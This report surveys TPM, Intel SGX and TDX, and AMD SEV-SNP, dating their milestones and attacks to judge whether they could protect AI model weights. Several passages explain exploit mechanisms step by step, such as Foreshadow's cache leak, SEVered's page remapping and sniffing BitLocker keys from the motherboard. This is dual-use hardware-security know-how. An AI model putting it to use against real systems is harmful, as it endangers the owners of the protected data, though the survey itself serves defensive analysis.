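The wiring between a separate TPM and the processor is another weakness. Sealing protects the disk key until the TPM releases it, but BitLocker's default setup then sends the key across the motherboard in readable form. Denis Andzakovic, a security researcher in New Zealand, showed in 2019 that someone with physical access to a laptop could read the key there. In 2024 another researcher did this in under a minute with a device costing less than $10. Requiring a PIN before the TPM releases the key stops a thief from doing this, but a server in a data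 centre normally has to restart without anyone there to type one.

Moving the TPM into the processor removes the exposed wires but does not stop physical attacks. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted secrets from AMD's firmware TPM with a few hours of access to the machine.

The most recent flaw, from June 2025, was in the reference code for TPM 2.0. The specification includes code that vendors can build into their own products. This makes compatible TPMs quicker to develop, as Microsoft points out, but it also lets one mistake spread to several manufacturers' products. The flaw allowed a program with access to the TPM to read memory beyond the data it had supplied, and possibly to crash the TPM. Whether it amounts to a core break depends on what each product keeps in the exposed memory. Vendors responded with firmware updates.

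### The measured lead times

The date of general availability depends on the function. IBM's 2002 laptops came with supported software for storing keys and encrypting files, so those functions became generally available at the same time as first silicon. Sealing a key to the state of the computer became generally available with Vista's general release in January 2007. The later date is more relevant to protecting model weights, because a key service must check a server's state before releasing a key.

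| Milestone | Date | Years after proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal (first public draft) | August 2000 | 0 |
| First silicon | May 2002 | 1.8 |
| General availability, key storage | May 2002 | 1.8 |
| General availability, sealing | January 2007 | 6.4 |
| Wide use, counted as 100 million PCs with the chip | about 2008 | about 8 |
| Dependable use of sealing, software attacks only | January 2009 | 8.4 |
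| Condition for running a new version of Windows | October 2021 | 21.2 |
| Dependable use, state with physical access | not reached by October 2026 | more than 26 |

Counting from the alliance's announcement in October 1999 would add ten months to each figure. Key storage alone reached dependable use in May 2004, 3.8 years after the proposal. Few people used it, however, so the two quiet years are weak evidence of dependability.

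The 2009 date applies to the TPM as a standard, and individual products had setbacks later. For an affected Infineon chip, the two-year count restarted when its owner could get the update, so it returned to dependable use in late 2019 at the earliest. The TPM may never reach the table's last milestone, because its designers chose from the start to leave physical protection to the manufacturers.

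## Intel SGX and its successor TDX

A TPM can protect a key, but it has to release the key to the main processor before a program can use it. Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a program while it runs on that processor, in an isolated area of memory called an enclave. Intel published the design in June 2013 and began selling chips with it about two years later. In August 2018, researchers showed that they could read the memory of any enclave and forge the signatures that prove a chip is genuine. By August 2023, researchers had published at least five more attacks on the hardware. Meanwhile, Intel dropped SGX from its new consumer chips, kept it on servers and introduced Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) to protect whole virtual machines.

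### How an enclave starts and proves what it is

SGX sets aside a region of the computer's memory for enclaves. The processor blocks every attempt to read this region from outside, even by the operating system or the firmware. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, a long analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe how a program gets in:

1. The operating system asks the processor to create an empty enclave, then has it copy the program in, in pages of 4 KB. The operating system can see everything it loads, so the program must not contain any secrets yet.
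2. The processor updates a hash as the pages arrive. The hash covers their contents, their positions and whether the program may write to them, so a host that swaps two pages gets a different result.
3. The operating system declares the enclave complete. The processor fixes the final hash, which engineers call the measurement, and allows no more loading.
4. Other software can now enter the enclave only at set points. If something interrupts the enclave, the processor saves its working data in protected memory and wipes the registers before the operating system takes over.

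Enclave data is readable only inside the processor chip. Before the data leaves for the memory chips, an encryption engine scrambles it and attaches a tag that reveals tampering. These protections do not stop replay, in which an attacker records an encrypted value with its valid tag and later puts both back, for example to restore an account balance that the owner has already spent.

The first version of SGX prevented this with an integrity tree. Every block of data has a version number that goes up with each write, and the tag depends on that number. The version numbers are also in ordinary memory, so a second layer of numbers protects them, a third protects the second, and so on up to a root that never leaves the chip. To restore an old block without being detected, an attacker would also have to restore every number above it, including the root, which the attacker can't change. According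 to *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025), if the processor finds a mismatch, the whole machine stops until someone restarts it.

Intel wrote a few enclaves of its own for attestation because the signature scheme was too complex to build into the processor's internal code. One of them, the quoting enclave, holds the chip's private attestation key and signs the measurement of another enclave on the same machine so that a remote customer can check it. The original protocol, EPID, protected the owner's privacy by hiding which chip had signed. According to Gramine, a project that helps developers run programs in enclaves, a customer using EPID had to contact Intel's attestation service for every check. A later protocol, DCAP, removed that requirement.

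Enclaves can also seal data, as a TPM does, using a key that only the right enclave on the same chip can derive. The quoting enclave stores its attestation key this way.

### What Intel left out at launch

SGX's threat model was more ambitious than the TPM's. It treated the operating system, the firmware, the memory chips and the wires between memory and processor as hostile. It excluded physical attacks on the processor chip and all side channels, including timing and power. In its developer guide, Intel wrote that SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks or reverse engineering" and that developers had to protect their enclaves against these.

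Costan and Devadas thought this was unreasonable. Intel's documentation grouped cache timing with complex physical attacks, although an ordinary program can carry it out. Many Intel processors also run two programs on one core at the same time, so a malicious host can run a spying program on the same core as an enclave. Developers could not fully defend themselves, because Intel did not publish enough about its caches for them to know what leaked.

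Victor Costan and Srinivas Devadas concluded in "Intel SGX Explained" (2016) that a security-conscious developer could not "in good conscience" rely on SGX. Devadas had helped design two competing processors, so he was not a neutral judge. But they warned that a cache attack on the quoting enclave would compromise SGX completely, and in 2018 a different kind of leak did so.

### From university designs to Xeon servers

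Most of the ideas in SGX came from universities. XOM, which Stanford researchers published in 2000, encrypted programs' memory and isolated the programs from the operating system that managed them, but it could not detect replay of old memory contents. AEGIS, published at MIT in 2003, added an integrity tree and attestation.

Intel presented SGX in three workshop papers in June 2013, which count as the proposal because they described the design in enough detail to recognise the later product. Schwarz and Gruss's *How Trusted Execution Environments Fuel Research on Microarchitectural Attacks* says SGX was introduced with Intel's Skylake processors in 2015. Skylake went on sale that August, but Intel did not enable SGX on the desktop versions until October. By June 2016 Intel had released development kits for Windows and Linux, so that month is a reasonable date for general availability.

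The standard Linux kernel did not support SGX until February 2021, more than five years after the first chips. Developers also needed Intel's approval before they could run a finished enclave on customers' machines. Costan and Devadas attributed this requirement to a licensing scheme described in Intel's patents, and worried that Intel could use it to decide which cloud businesses succeeded.

Cloud companies were also slow to offer SGX. Microsoft opened a preview of its SGX machines in September 2017 and made them generally available in spring 2020. The first version of SGX had only about 96 MB of protected memory for all the enclaves on a machine, which was enough for a service that manages encryption keys but not for a large database. Intel's Ice Lake server processors raised the limit to up to 512 GB per processor in April 2021.

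In the same year, Intel began to leave SGX out of new consumer processors. PCs with these processors could not play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, because the discs' copy protection depended on SGX.

TDX followed a similar path. Intel published the specifications around September 2020. The first processors with TDX came out in January 2023, but only a few large cloud companies could use the feature until the next generation arrived that December. Google made TDX machines generally available in autumn 2024. An Intel software module runs between the cloud operator's software and the protected virtual machine and controls what passes between them. TDX uses an SGX quoting enclave for remote attestation, so a stolen SGX attestation key can undermine TDX as well.

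### Attacks on enclave programs before 2018

Researchers attacked enclaves within months of the first chips. *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (defuse.ca, 2023) points out that every attack before 2018 depended on a weakness in a particular enclave program rather than in SGX itself.

In one attack, a malicious operating system marks an enclave's memory pages as missing. Each time the enclave needs a page, it triggers a request to the operating system, so the attacker gets a list of the pages used. If the enclave is running an image-processing program, this list can reveal a lot about the picture. A program that uses the same pages regardless of the secret would reveal nothing in this way.

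Early attempts to use Spectre against SGX had the same limit, because the attacker first had to find a suitable sequence of instructions in the enclave's own code. Spectre, published in January 2018, makes a processor briefly run the wrong instructions. Intel (2018) told SGX developers that they would have to fix one variant in their software, because a processor update could not fix it. None of these attacks is a core break, since a flawless program would have resisted them.

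### Foreshadow

Foreshadow worked even if the enclave's code was perfect. It relied on the cache traces that speculative reads leave behind, in this case reads that the processor starts before it knows whether the program is allowed to make them. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, explain how they read a secret one byte at a time:

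1. The attacker gets the secret into the processor's L1 cache, where enclave data is unencrypted. Running the enclave is enough. An attacker who controls the operating system can skip even that, because the instruction that reloads a stored enclave page puts the whole decrypted page into the cache.
2. The attacker marks the page as missing and tries to read it. A read from outside an enclave normally returns a dummy value. With the page marked as missing, the processor fails to apply this protection in time and briefly passes the real byte to the attacker's next instructions.
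3. Those instructions use the byte to choose one of 256 slots in the attacker's own memory, one slot for each value a byte can have, and read it.
4. The processor notices the forbidden read and cancels everything, but the chosen slot is still in the cache. The attacker times a read of every slot, and the fastest one gives away the byte.

A program without administrator rights could carry out the basic version of the Foreshadow attack. Intel's documentation had stated that "enclave memory cannot be read or written from outside the enclave", whatever the attacker's privileges. The threat model excluded side channels but included this guarantee, so Foreshadow counts as a core break.

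The researchers then attacked Intel's quoting enclave. They read its sealing key, used it to decrypt the chip's attestation key and signed false attestation documents, which Intel's service accepted. To protect privacy, EPID signatures did not identify the chip that made them, so an attacker with one stolen key could impersonate any SGX machine until Intel revoked the key.

Two teams discovered the flaw independently. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that a team at KU Leuven in Belgium told Intel about it on 3 January 2018, and that a team from Israel, the United States and Australia did so on 23 January. The teams published in August. Intel confirmed that the attack affected all its Core processors with SGX, from the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, but not its smaller Atom chips. Intel also found that the same flaw could expose other customers' virtual machines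 in a cloud.

*Researchers Break Through Intel's Security Wall* (2018), a statement from Technion, the Israeli university involved, says patches were already out by the day of the conference talk. The patches combined operating system changes with new microcode, the processor's updatable internal code. Intel's new desktop chips of October 2018 had a hardware fix.

Companies that sold SGX software defended SGX. Fortanix (2020) argued that nobody had broken the SGX architecture, only the microarchitecture, meaning the way Intel built its chips. Anjuna quoted Foreshadow's discoverers, who had said much the same. The distinction is useful to chip designers, because a better chip could keep the SGX design, but it doesn't help customers much, since only Intel's chips had SGX.

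### Five more breaks in five years

Foreshadow was the first of a series. These are the main attacks that followed:

| Attack | Published | Promise broken | Chips affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plundervolt | December 2019 | Correct computation, and through it secrecy | Core processors from Skylake to the 10th generation, and related small servers | Microcode and firmware that lock the voltage control |
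| Load value injection | March 2020 | Secrecy | Mainly Skylake and its successors before Ice Lake | Changes to compilers, then new chips |
| SGAxe | June 2020 | Secrecy and attestation | Skylake and several successors | Microcode |
| ÆPIC Leak | August 2022 | Secrecy and attestation | Ice Lake, including servers | Microcode |
| Downfall | August 2023 | Secrecy | Skylake to Ice Lake, including servers | Microcode, with a loss of speed |

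Plundervolt used a control that lets software lower a processor's voltage to save power. When the voltage was slightly too low, some multiplications and encryption steps gave wrong results. The researchers recovered encryption keys from these results. They could also make a bug-free enclave reserve too little memory and then write past the end of that memory.

In load value injection, the attacker reversed the usual direction of a leak by planting a false value in one of the processor's internal buffers. The enclave briefly calculated with that value in a way that exposed its secrets. For existing chips, Intel had compilers add a barrier after vulnerable memory reads. The researchers measured slowdowns of 2 to 19 times for full protection. This attack is harder to classify than Foreshadow because it needs suitable instructions inside the enclave. However, programs that followed every known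 rule contained such instructions, so it's better to treat it as a core break than as bad programming.

SGAxe stole attestation keys using CacheOut, an attack published that January. CacheOut extracted data from the cache even though Intel had already patched several similar leaks, and Intel did not release a microcode update against it until June. According to defuse.ca, the researchers extracted data before they knew why it was leaking.

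ÆPIC Leak needed no careful timing. Modern processors have unused gaps between the registers that manage interrupts. Reading one of these gaps could return old data from the processor's internal storage, including data from an enclave. The researchers again obtained keys for forging attestations. They told Intel in December 2021, eight months before publication, according to *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (sgx.fail), the website of a study of SGX attacks.

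Daniel Moghimi, who had also worked on TPM-Fail, found the Downfall vulnerability in an instruction that collects scattered data from memory. The flaw could leak what other programs had left in a shared buffer, including secrets from enclaves. Intel's fix slowed some programs by up to 50%.

### Why the breaks kept coming

An enclave runs on the same processor core as the attacker's programs. Schwarz and Gruss write that leaking data through shared hardware requires a component that the attacker and victim both use, whose state depends on the victim's data and is visible to the attacker. Caches, internal buffers and the circuits that predict a program's next step can all meet these conditions. The Plundervolt attack needed only a shared voltage supply.

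Intel's early fixes closed one leak at a time. When an enclave stopped running, SGX cleared the processor's record of where the enclave's pages were, but its original design did not clear the caches or buffers. Schwarz and Gruss cite two 2019 attacks, ZombieLoad and RIDL, that took data from buffers and worked even on chips with hardware fixes for Foreshadow.

The threat model also gave attackers unusual control. A malicious operating system can repeatedly interrupt an enclave and decide which other programs run beside it. The enclave has only the rights of an ordinary program, so its defenses are more limited than the attacker's options.

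Sharing the cache had been a reasonable engineering decision. Costan and Devadas describe SGX as leaving the most speed-sensitive parts of the processor unchanged. Sanctum, which Devadas helped design, gave each enclave its own section of the shared cache, but this made programs' use of the cache less flexible. Sanctum did not protect against physical attacks, so it would not have fully replaced SGX.

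The breaks in SGX exposed real flaws, but their number partly reflects how many people were looking. SGX was sold in cheap PCs, and Schwarz and Gruss argue that it made research easier because the attacker was allowed to control the whole machine.

### The price of a larger protected memory

Intel dropped the integrity tree when it brought SGX to large servers. The first version of SGX reserved 128 MB of memory and used about a quarter of it for the tree and the tags. At the same rate, they would take up 128 GB of a 512 GB protected memory. That memory is 4,096 times as large, so a tree in which each number protects eight below it would need four more levels (8⁴ = 4,096). The processor might then have to check several more numbers for a single read.

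The newer servers encrypt memory without an integrity tree, and TDX uses the same encryption. According to Kisand and Randmets, this encryption still keeps data secret and protects its integrity at least against software attackers, but it is not meant to stop physical replay attacks. They also say that an observer of the old SGX could not tell whether two encrypted values contained the same data. The new encryption does not hide this, and the memory-bus attacks of 2025 exploited that weakness.

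For AI weights, accepting weaker protection against physical attacks in exchange for larger memory was probably unavoidable. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 TB at one byte per parameter, and the original SGX could have held roughly one ten-thousandth of it. But weights need stronger protection against physical attacks, because Security Level 5 assumes an attacker who can reach the hardware.

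### Attacks on TDX up to 2026

Intel looked for outside help earlier with TDX than it had with SGX. Google's security teams spent nine months examining TDX with Intel and reported ten vulnerabilities in April 2023, before most customers could use it. Intel fixed nearly all of them in the code.

Academic researchers also found flaws in TDX. In the Heckler attack of 2024, a malicious host sent fake interrupts to a protected virtual machine to change how its programs behaved. Changes to Linux stopped the attack on TDX, so the flaw was closer to a weakness in the protected software than to a break in TDX itself. TDXdown, also from 2024, defeated a feature meant to prevent a host from running a virtual machine one instruction at a time. Intel fixed the feature in a new version of the TDX module, but in 2025 an attack called TDXploit got around the protection again.

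Running a program one instruction at a time makes side-channel measurements much more precise, though it doesn't by itself reveal the program's memory. Intel expects developers to write code that doesn't leak through side channels, so these attacks are not clear core breaks under its threat model. However, an AI company could hardly check an entire operating system for such leaks.

In a second review, published in February 2026, Google and Intel found a more serious flaw that let a malicious host switch a virtual machine into debugging mode while moving it to another server, and then read its memory. This flaw does meet the definition of a core break. Intel had a fix ready at publication, so the two-year count continues.

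### Whether SGX was ever dependable

SGX met the literal terms of the test for dependable use in June 2018, two years after general availability. Foreshadow became public two months later. The flaw had been in the chips from the start, and Intel had known about it since January. Two groups of researchers could already break SGX in June, when its clean record seemed to justify trusting it.

Foreshadow did not restart the count, because patches came out at the same time. Load value injection did, because the affected chips never got a full repair, only compiler changes that work around the flaw. The newer servers have a separate count, which starts in April 2021. If a patch counts as soon as the owner can install it, they passed the threshold in April 2023. But a remote customer needs attestation to reject unpatched machines, and after ÆPIC Leak became public, Intel did not begin enforcing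 this until late November 2022. If a patch counts only once attestation enforces it, Downfall would also have restarted the count, and the servers could not have passed before August 2025.

defuse.ca would have set a higher bar. It advised developers in 2023 to wait until researchers found an attestation-breaking flaw only about once every three years. Until then, they should expect a public break in the near future and as much as 6 to 12 months without a full fix. Against well-funded attackers with physical access, it thought no TEE would ever be safe.

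Many services kept using SGX anyway. The messaging service Signal has used it since 2017 to find out, without seeing a user's address book, which of their contacts are also on Signal. If SGX fails, this lookup is about as private as it would have been on an ordinary server, so SGX adds protection even if it's unreliable.

Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private, stored the same master key in each of its enclaves. In 2022, sgx.fail extracted that key with ÆPIC Leak. Funds were generally safe because the blockchain did not rely on SGX to protect them, but nobody could make past transactions private again. Secret Network's documentation had described attacks on SGX as theoretical or as needing a laboratory. PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs, accepted unpatched machines because few customers would update their firmware to watch a film. sgx.fail used Foreshadow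 on one such machine to get the disc keys.

Even so, sgx.fail recommends that developers keep using SGX to make attacks harder, with other defences for when it fails. That is sensible for a service that can recover from a break. A developer whose model weights are stolen is in a situation closer to that of Secret Network's users, because changing the key does not protect the copy the thief already has.

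### The measured lead times

| Milestone | SGX | Years after proposal | TDX | Years after proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier academic research | 2000 (XOM) | about 13 before | same | about 20 before |
| Proposal | June 2013 | 0 | September 2020 | 0 |
| First silicon | October 2015 | 2.3 | January 2023 | 2.3 |
| General availability | June 2016 | 3.0 | autumn 2024 | about 4 |
| First core break | August 2018 | 5.2 | February 2026 | 5.4 |
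| Repair available | August 2018 (microcode) | 5.2 | February 2026 | 5.4 |
| Dependable use, vendor's threat model | June 2018, lost in March 2020 | 5.0 | autumn 2026 at the earliest | about 6 |
| Dependable use, newer SGX servers | April 2023, or August 2025 at the earliest by the stricter standard | 9.8, or at least 12.2 | – | – |
| Dependable use, state with physical access | not reached by October 2026 | more than 13.3 | not reached by October 2026 | more than 6 |

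TDX took about a year longer than SGX to reach general availability, although Intel already had memory encryption and an attestation system to build on. This was partly because cloud companies had to adapt their own software before they could offer protected virtual machines, while a developer could try SGX on a single PC.

SGX took 2.3 years to go from publication to first silicon, compared with the five years that AMD's engineers give for a new processor. Intel almost certainly began designing Skylake well before June 2013, so much of that work was already under way when it published SGX. The 2.3 years therefore apply only to hardware that a vendor has already announced.

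## AMD SEV in three versions

AMD designed Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) to protect whole virtual machines rather than parts of programs, and began selling it before the protection was complete. The first version, on chips from 2017, encrypted a virtual machine's memory but left its registers readable and let the cloud operator's software move the encrypted data around. AMD added register encryption in SEV-ES (Encrypted State) and control over who may write to memory in SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging). The first SEV-SNP chips shipped in early 2021, almost three years after researchers first broke SEV.

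### What each version added

A hypervisor is the software that starts a server's virtual machines, gives them memory and switches between them. On an ordinary server, it can read everything inside them. SEV gives each virtual machine its own encryption key. The memory controller encrypts data with that key, so a hypervisor that reads the machine's memory gets only scrambled bytes. According to AMD's white paper on SNP (2020), the hardware creates the key at random and keeps it in registers that software cannot read. The AMD Secure Processor, which runs SEV's firmware, manages the keys.

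Registers hold the values a program is working on, sometimes including encryption keys. Whenever the hypervisor takes over from a virtual machine, the processor saves that machine's registers. SEV saved them in readable form, but SEV-ES encrypts them.

Neither version stopped the hypervisor from tampering with memory it could not read. The hypervisor could replace a page with an older encrypted copy. It also controlled the table that maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory, so it could swap one page for another without the virtual machine detecting it.

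SNP adds a second table, the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of every 4 KB page. AMD's rule is that a virtual machine reading a private page must get the value it last wrote there, or else an error. The processor enforces it like this:

1. The hypervisor assigns a page to a virtual machine. The table now records which machine owns the page and at which address the page should appear.
2. The virtual machine confirms the page with an instruction that only it can use.
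3. If the hypervisor later tries to write to the page, the processor finds the wrong owner in the table and blocks the write.
4. If the hypervisor swaps in a different page, the machine has never confirmed that one, so it gets an error instead of false data.

Each entry takes 16 bytes, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. Together, the entries take up 0.4% of memory, or about 4 GB on a server with 1 TB, compared with about a quarter for the first version of SGX. SNP needs less space because it checks who writes to memory rather than checking the data. An attacker who interferes with the memory chips directly bypasses that check, which made the memory-bus attacks of 2025 possible.

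AMD also changed its assumptions about the attacker. It describes SEV and SEV-ES as designed for a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that may have flaws but is not malicious. For SNP, it assumes that the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and any plugged-in device may all be malicious and working together.

### Dating the three versions

AMD introduced SEV by August 2016 at the latest, the date of the earliest talk in its list of presentations. The first chips with SEV, the EPYC 7001 series, followed in 2017.

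The SEV-ES white paper is dated February 2017, a few months before those chips went on sale, so AMD had already described how to fill one of SEV's gaps when customers bought the first version. AMD's feature table lists encrypted registers under the EPYC 7002 series, which arrived in 2019. The Record's *Two attacks disclosed against AMD's SEV virtual machine protection system* (2021) says AMD released SEV-ES in 2017, but that is the year of the white paper.

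The SNP white paper came out in January 2020. AMD had given a talk about protection from malicious hypervisors two months earlier, so a stricter reading would date the proposal to November 2019. Chips with SNP, the EPYC 7003 series (code name Milan), began shipping in early 2021.

AMD had probably been planning SNP for much longer than these dates suggest. When Linux developers merged part of the code in 2024, AMD engineer Borislav Petkov called SNP the ultimate goal of the company's confidential computing work, as quoted in Phoronix's *AMD With Upstream Linux Nears "The Ultimate Goal Of Confidential Computing"*.

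### How long Linux took to host SNP

Linux can run as a guest inside the protected virtual machine or as the host, where it provides the hypervisor that starts the machine. It gained support for these roles at different times. A company needs host support to offer SNP on its own servers.

Linux 4.16 added host support for SEV in April 2018, within a year of the first chips. Linux 5.11 added host support for SEV-ES in February 2021, more than a year after the EPYC 7002 series went on sale.

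SNP took much longer. AMD published a patched version of Linux when the chips came out and then tried to get its changes into the standard kernel. *Add AMD Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) Guest Support* (Singh, 2022), which AMD posted for review in March 2022, was the twelfth version of the guest code and had 46 patches. Linux 5.19 included the guest code that summer. *Add AMD Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) Hypervisor Support* (Roth, 2023), the eleventh version of the host code, was posted for review at the end of 2023. Kernel developers accepted half of the host code for Linux 6.9 in March 2024, but the half for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, was not ready.

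The KVM code went into Linux 6.11, released in September 2024, after what Phoronix's *Initial AMD SEV-SNP KVM Guest VM Support Merged Into Linux 6.11* describes as a lengthy review. Unmodified Linux therefore couldn't host SNP guests until about three and a half years after the first chips and 4.7 years after the white paper.

Companies could use SNP before then by running a host kernel with AMD's separate patches, which AMD recommended in a set-up guide. But they would have had to combine those patches with every Linux security update themselves. Part of the delay probably came from the ownership table. The rest of the kernel is designed to write to any page of memory, and with SNP the processor blocks some of those writes.

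### Why cloud firms adopted it faster than SGX

Microsoft made SNP machines generally available on Azure in 2022, between one and two years after the first chips. It did not have to wait for Linux because Azure runs on Microsoft's own hypervisor. Amazon and Google announced SNP support in 2023. SNP includes the register encryption of SEV-ES, so customers of these clouds got that too. With SGX, Microsoft took about four and a half years to go from the first chips to general availability on Azure.

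A customer can move an existing program, such as a web server, into an SNP machine without recompiling it, whereas SGX developers had to adapt their programs to a small enclave. The operating system does need some support for SNP, but Microsoft handles most of that in a small trusted layer of its own. In AMD's own tests, SNP slowed a standard processor benchmark by about 4% and server software written in Java by 2%.

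First-generation SEV had the same advantage but took longer to reach cloud services. Google began offering SEV machines in 2020, three years after the first chips. A likely reason is that an EPYC 7001 chip had only enough encryption keys to protect 15 virtual machines at once. The EPYC 7002 had enough for 509. Cloud management software also wasn't ready. In January 2019, developers of OpenStack, which many companies use to run private clouds, were still discussing a proposal to let it start SEV machines.

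### The attacks that SNP answered

SEVered, published in 2018, got around SEV's encryption without breaking it. The attacker controls the hypervisor and repeatedly requests the same file from a web server inside the virtual machine. After finding the memory page that holds the file, the attacker uses the hypervisor to point the file's address to another page. The server then reads that page, which the hardware decrypts, and sends its contents to the attacker. By repeating this, the attacker can copy all of the virtual machine's memory.

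The Record dates the SEVered attack to June 2018 and the SEVurity attack to April 2020. In SEVurity, which also worked against SEV-ES, researchers moved encrypted blocks around in memory to form code of the attacker's choosing.

Two more attacks followed in May 2021. SEVerity injected code by exploiting the hypervisor's control of page addresses. undeSErVed trust exploited a weakness in attestation. SEV's measurement of a virtual machine stayed the same if someone rearranged its memory, so a malicious hypervisor could turn approved contents into a different program. SGX had avoided this problem by including each page's position in its measurement.

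AMD (2021) responded to both May attacks by recommending SNP on third-generation EPYC chips. It advised owners of older chips to follow security best practices. No update could help them, since those chips do not support SNP.

The lead times below count SEVered as a core break because customers could reasonably have expected SEV to withstand an exploited hypervisor. AMD's SNP paper introduces SEV as a technology for isolating virtual machines from the hypervisor, and a "vulnerable" hypervisor becomes a malicious one as soon as somebody exploits it. AMD maintains that a fully malicious hypervisor is outside the threat model of SEV-ES, and by that standard SEVered defeated no protection that AMD had promised.

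### Reading secrets from encrypted memory

SNP blocks the hypervisor from writing to protected pages, but AMD originally let it read them, since it would see only encrypted data. This turned out to leak information. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes and follows this rule:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the readable block, C is the encrypted block, and E is encryption with the virtual machine's key. T depends on the block's address, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. Because of T, the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. But the key and T stay the same at any one address, so the same P always produces the same C there.

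Suppose a program processes a secret key bit by bit and stores each bit in the same otherwise unchanged block of memory. The encrypted block then takes only two values, and the hypervisor can record their order and recover the whole key once it identifies which value stands for 1. This leak, called a ciphertext side channel, exists even in code that always takes the same time and uses the same memory addresses, which is the usual defence against side channels.

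CipherLeaks, presented in August 2021, used this method on the saved registers of virtual machines. AMD released firmware that protects those registers, but only on chips with SNP. The rest of the memory stayed exposed. The Heracles attack (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) used the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages. Another attack, CipherSteal, recovered the input data of neural networks running in TEEs.

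AMD's hardware countermeasure is ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted pages. It came with Zen 5, whose first server chips went on sale in late 2024, more than three years after CipherLeaks.

### Attacks on SNP itself

Once SNP had closed the gaps in SEV, researchers looked for ways around the ownership table or the firmware that sets it up. These are the main results:

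| Attack | Published | What an attacker could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | November 2023 | Discard a virtual machine's recent writes | Microcode |
| BadRAM | December 2024 | Reach protected data through a second address | Firmware check at start-up |
| EntrySign | early 2025 | Load forged microcode | Microcode and firmware |
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Change the ownership table during start-up | Firmware |
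| StackWarp | January 2026 | Alter a register that tracks a program's working data | Microcode |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Stop the table from getting its first entries | Firmware |
| Mior | November 2026 | The same, by redirecting the entries to a device | Firmware, with platform updates due in December |

CacheWarp is the clearest failure of SNP's main rule. The processor has an instruction that empties its cache without saving the contents to memory. A malicious hypervisor could use it to discard a virtual machine's latest write and restore the old value. The ownership table did not prevent this because the attack involved no forbidden write. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CacheWarp let attackers break into encrypted virtual machines and gain higher privileges in them. StackWarp, an attack from the same German research centre, could recover a private key from a single faulty signature.

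BadRAM is harder to classify. The attacker changes a small chip on a memory module so that the module reports twice its real capacity. Two addresses then lead to the same data, and the ownership table protects only one of them. SNP is supposed to prevent such duplicates, but changing the chip normally requires physical access, which AMD largely excludes from its threat model.

The most recent attacks exploit the period when the table is being set up. The table is in ordinary memory and cannot protect itself until the Secure Processor has filled it in. Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich showed in *RMPocalypse* (2025) that a single well-timed write defeats SNP on every processor generation that supports it.

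In the Mior attack, another ETH Zurich team redirected the Secure Processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card, so part of the real table stayed empty. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team could then read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. It could also make a malicious machine's attestation report describe a harmless one. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent either attack. The team tested one Zen 5 chip and needed control of the BIOS and the hypervisor, which SNP's threat model allows an attacker to have.

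Fabricked had exploited the same kind of weakness months earlier, but Mior is a separate flaw that AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces this family of attacks to one design assumption, that the wiring inside the chip always delivers the Secure Processor's data to the right place. More attacks of this kind seem likely as long as untrusted software can change that routing.

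### The seed behind Milan's attestation keys

SEV and SEV-ES signed attestation reports with one fixed key per chip. In 2019 Robert Buhren and colleagues showed that an attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract this key and then forge reports for any firmware version. Later firmware updates did not help because the key stayed the same.

SNP was supposed to solve this with a different signing key for each firmware version. The chip contains a secret root seed. In simplified form, firmware with version number v receives only this value:

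value for version v = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version 10 gets the seed after 245 rounds of hashing, and version 11 gets it after 244. Version 11 can therefore calculate version 10's value by hashing once more, but version 10 cannot calculate version 11's, so an attacker who breaks old firmware can't sign as if the chip were up to date.

This works only while the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, report that they extracted the seed from an EPYC Milan chip using software alone. They got into the Secure Processor through a firmware flaw that AMD had listed in 2021. They then found that AMD had protected the stored seed against reading but not against every kind of tampering. Anyone with the seed can produce a valid signature for any firmware version, including future ones.

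Shen and Qin told AMD about the extraction on 8 April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that no action was necessary, since the attack depends on an already known flaw. I find this unconvincing, because the versioned keys exist to keep attestation trustworthy after somebody breaks old firmware. The result applies to Milan, and Shen and Qin did not show that newer generations have the same weakness.

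In 2021 Buhren and colleagues had already extracted such seeds from three generations of AMD chips by disturbing their power supply. The threat model excluded this attack because it was physical. Five years later, the seeds could be extracted without physical access. A developer choosing hardware to protect against state attackers should therefore take excluded physical attacks seriously, even if its building is well guarded.

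### New chips against new firmware

SEVered appeared in June 2018, and customers waited almost three years for silicon that stopped the attack, until the first SNP chips in early 2021. They also had to buy new servers to get it. Firmware fixes took months. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and the paper came out in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so AMD had about eight months to prepare a fix. AMD released microcode against StackWarp in July and October 2025, before the attack became public.

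Fixing a flaw that takes a chip maker by surprise would probably take even longer than three years. AMD had a fix for SEVered in that time because it was already building one. Its engineers say a new processor takes about five years, so work on Milan must have begun before SEVered. AMD also had early warning, because Felicitas Hetzelt and Buhren had analysed the weaknesses of encrypted virtual machines in 2017.

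### The measured lead times

| Milestone | Date | Years after SEV proposal | Years after SNP proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV proposal | August 2016 | 0 | – |
| SEV first silicon | 2017 | about 1 | – |
| SEV general availability (Linux) | April 2018 | 1.7 | – |
| First core break of SEV | June 2018 | 1.8 | – |
| SNP proposal | January 2020 | 3.4 | 0 |
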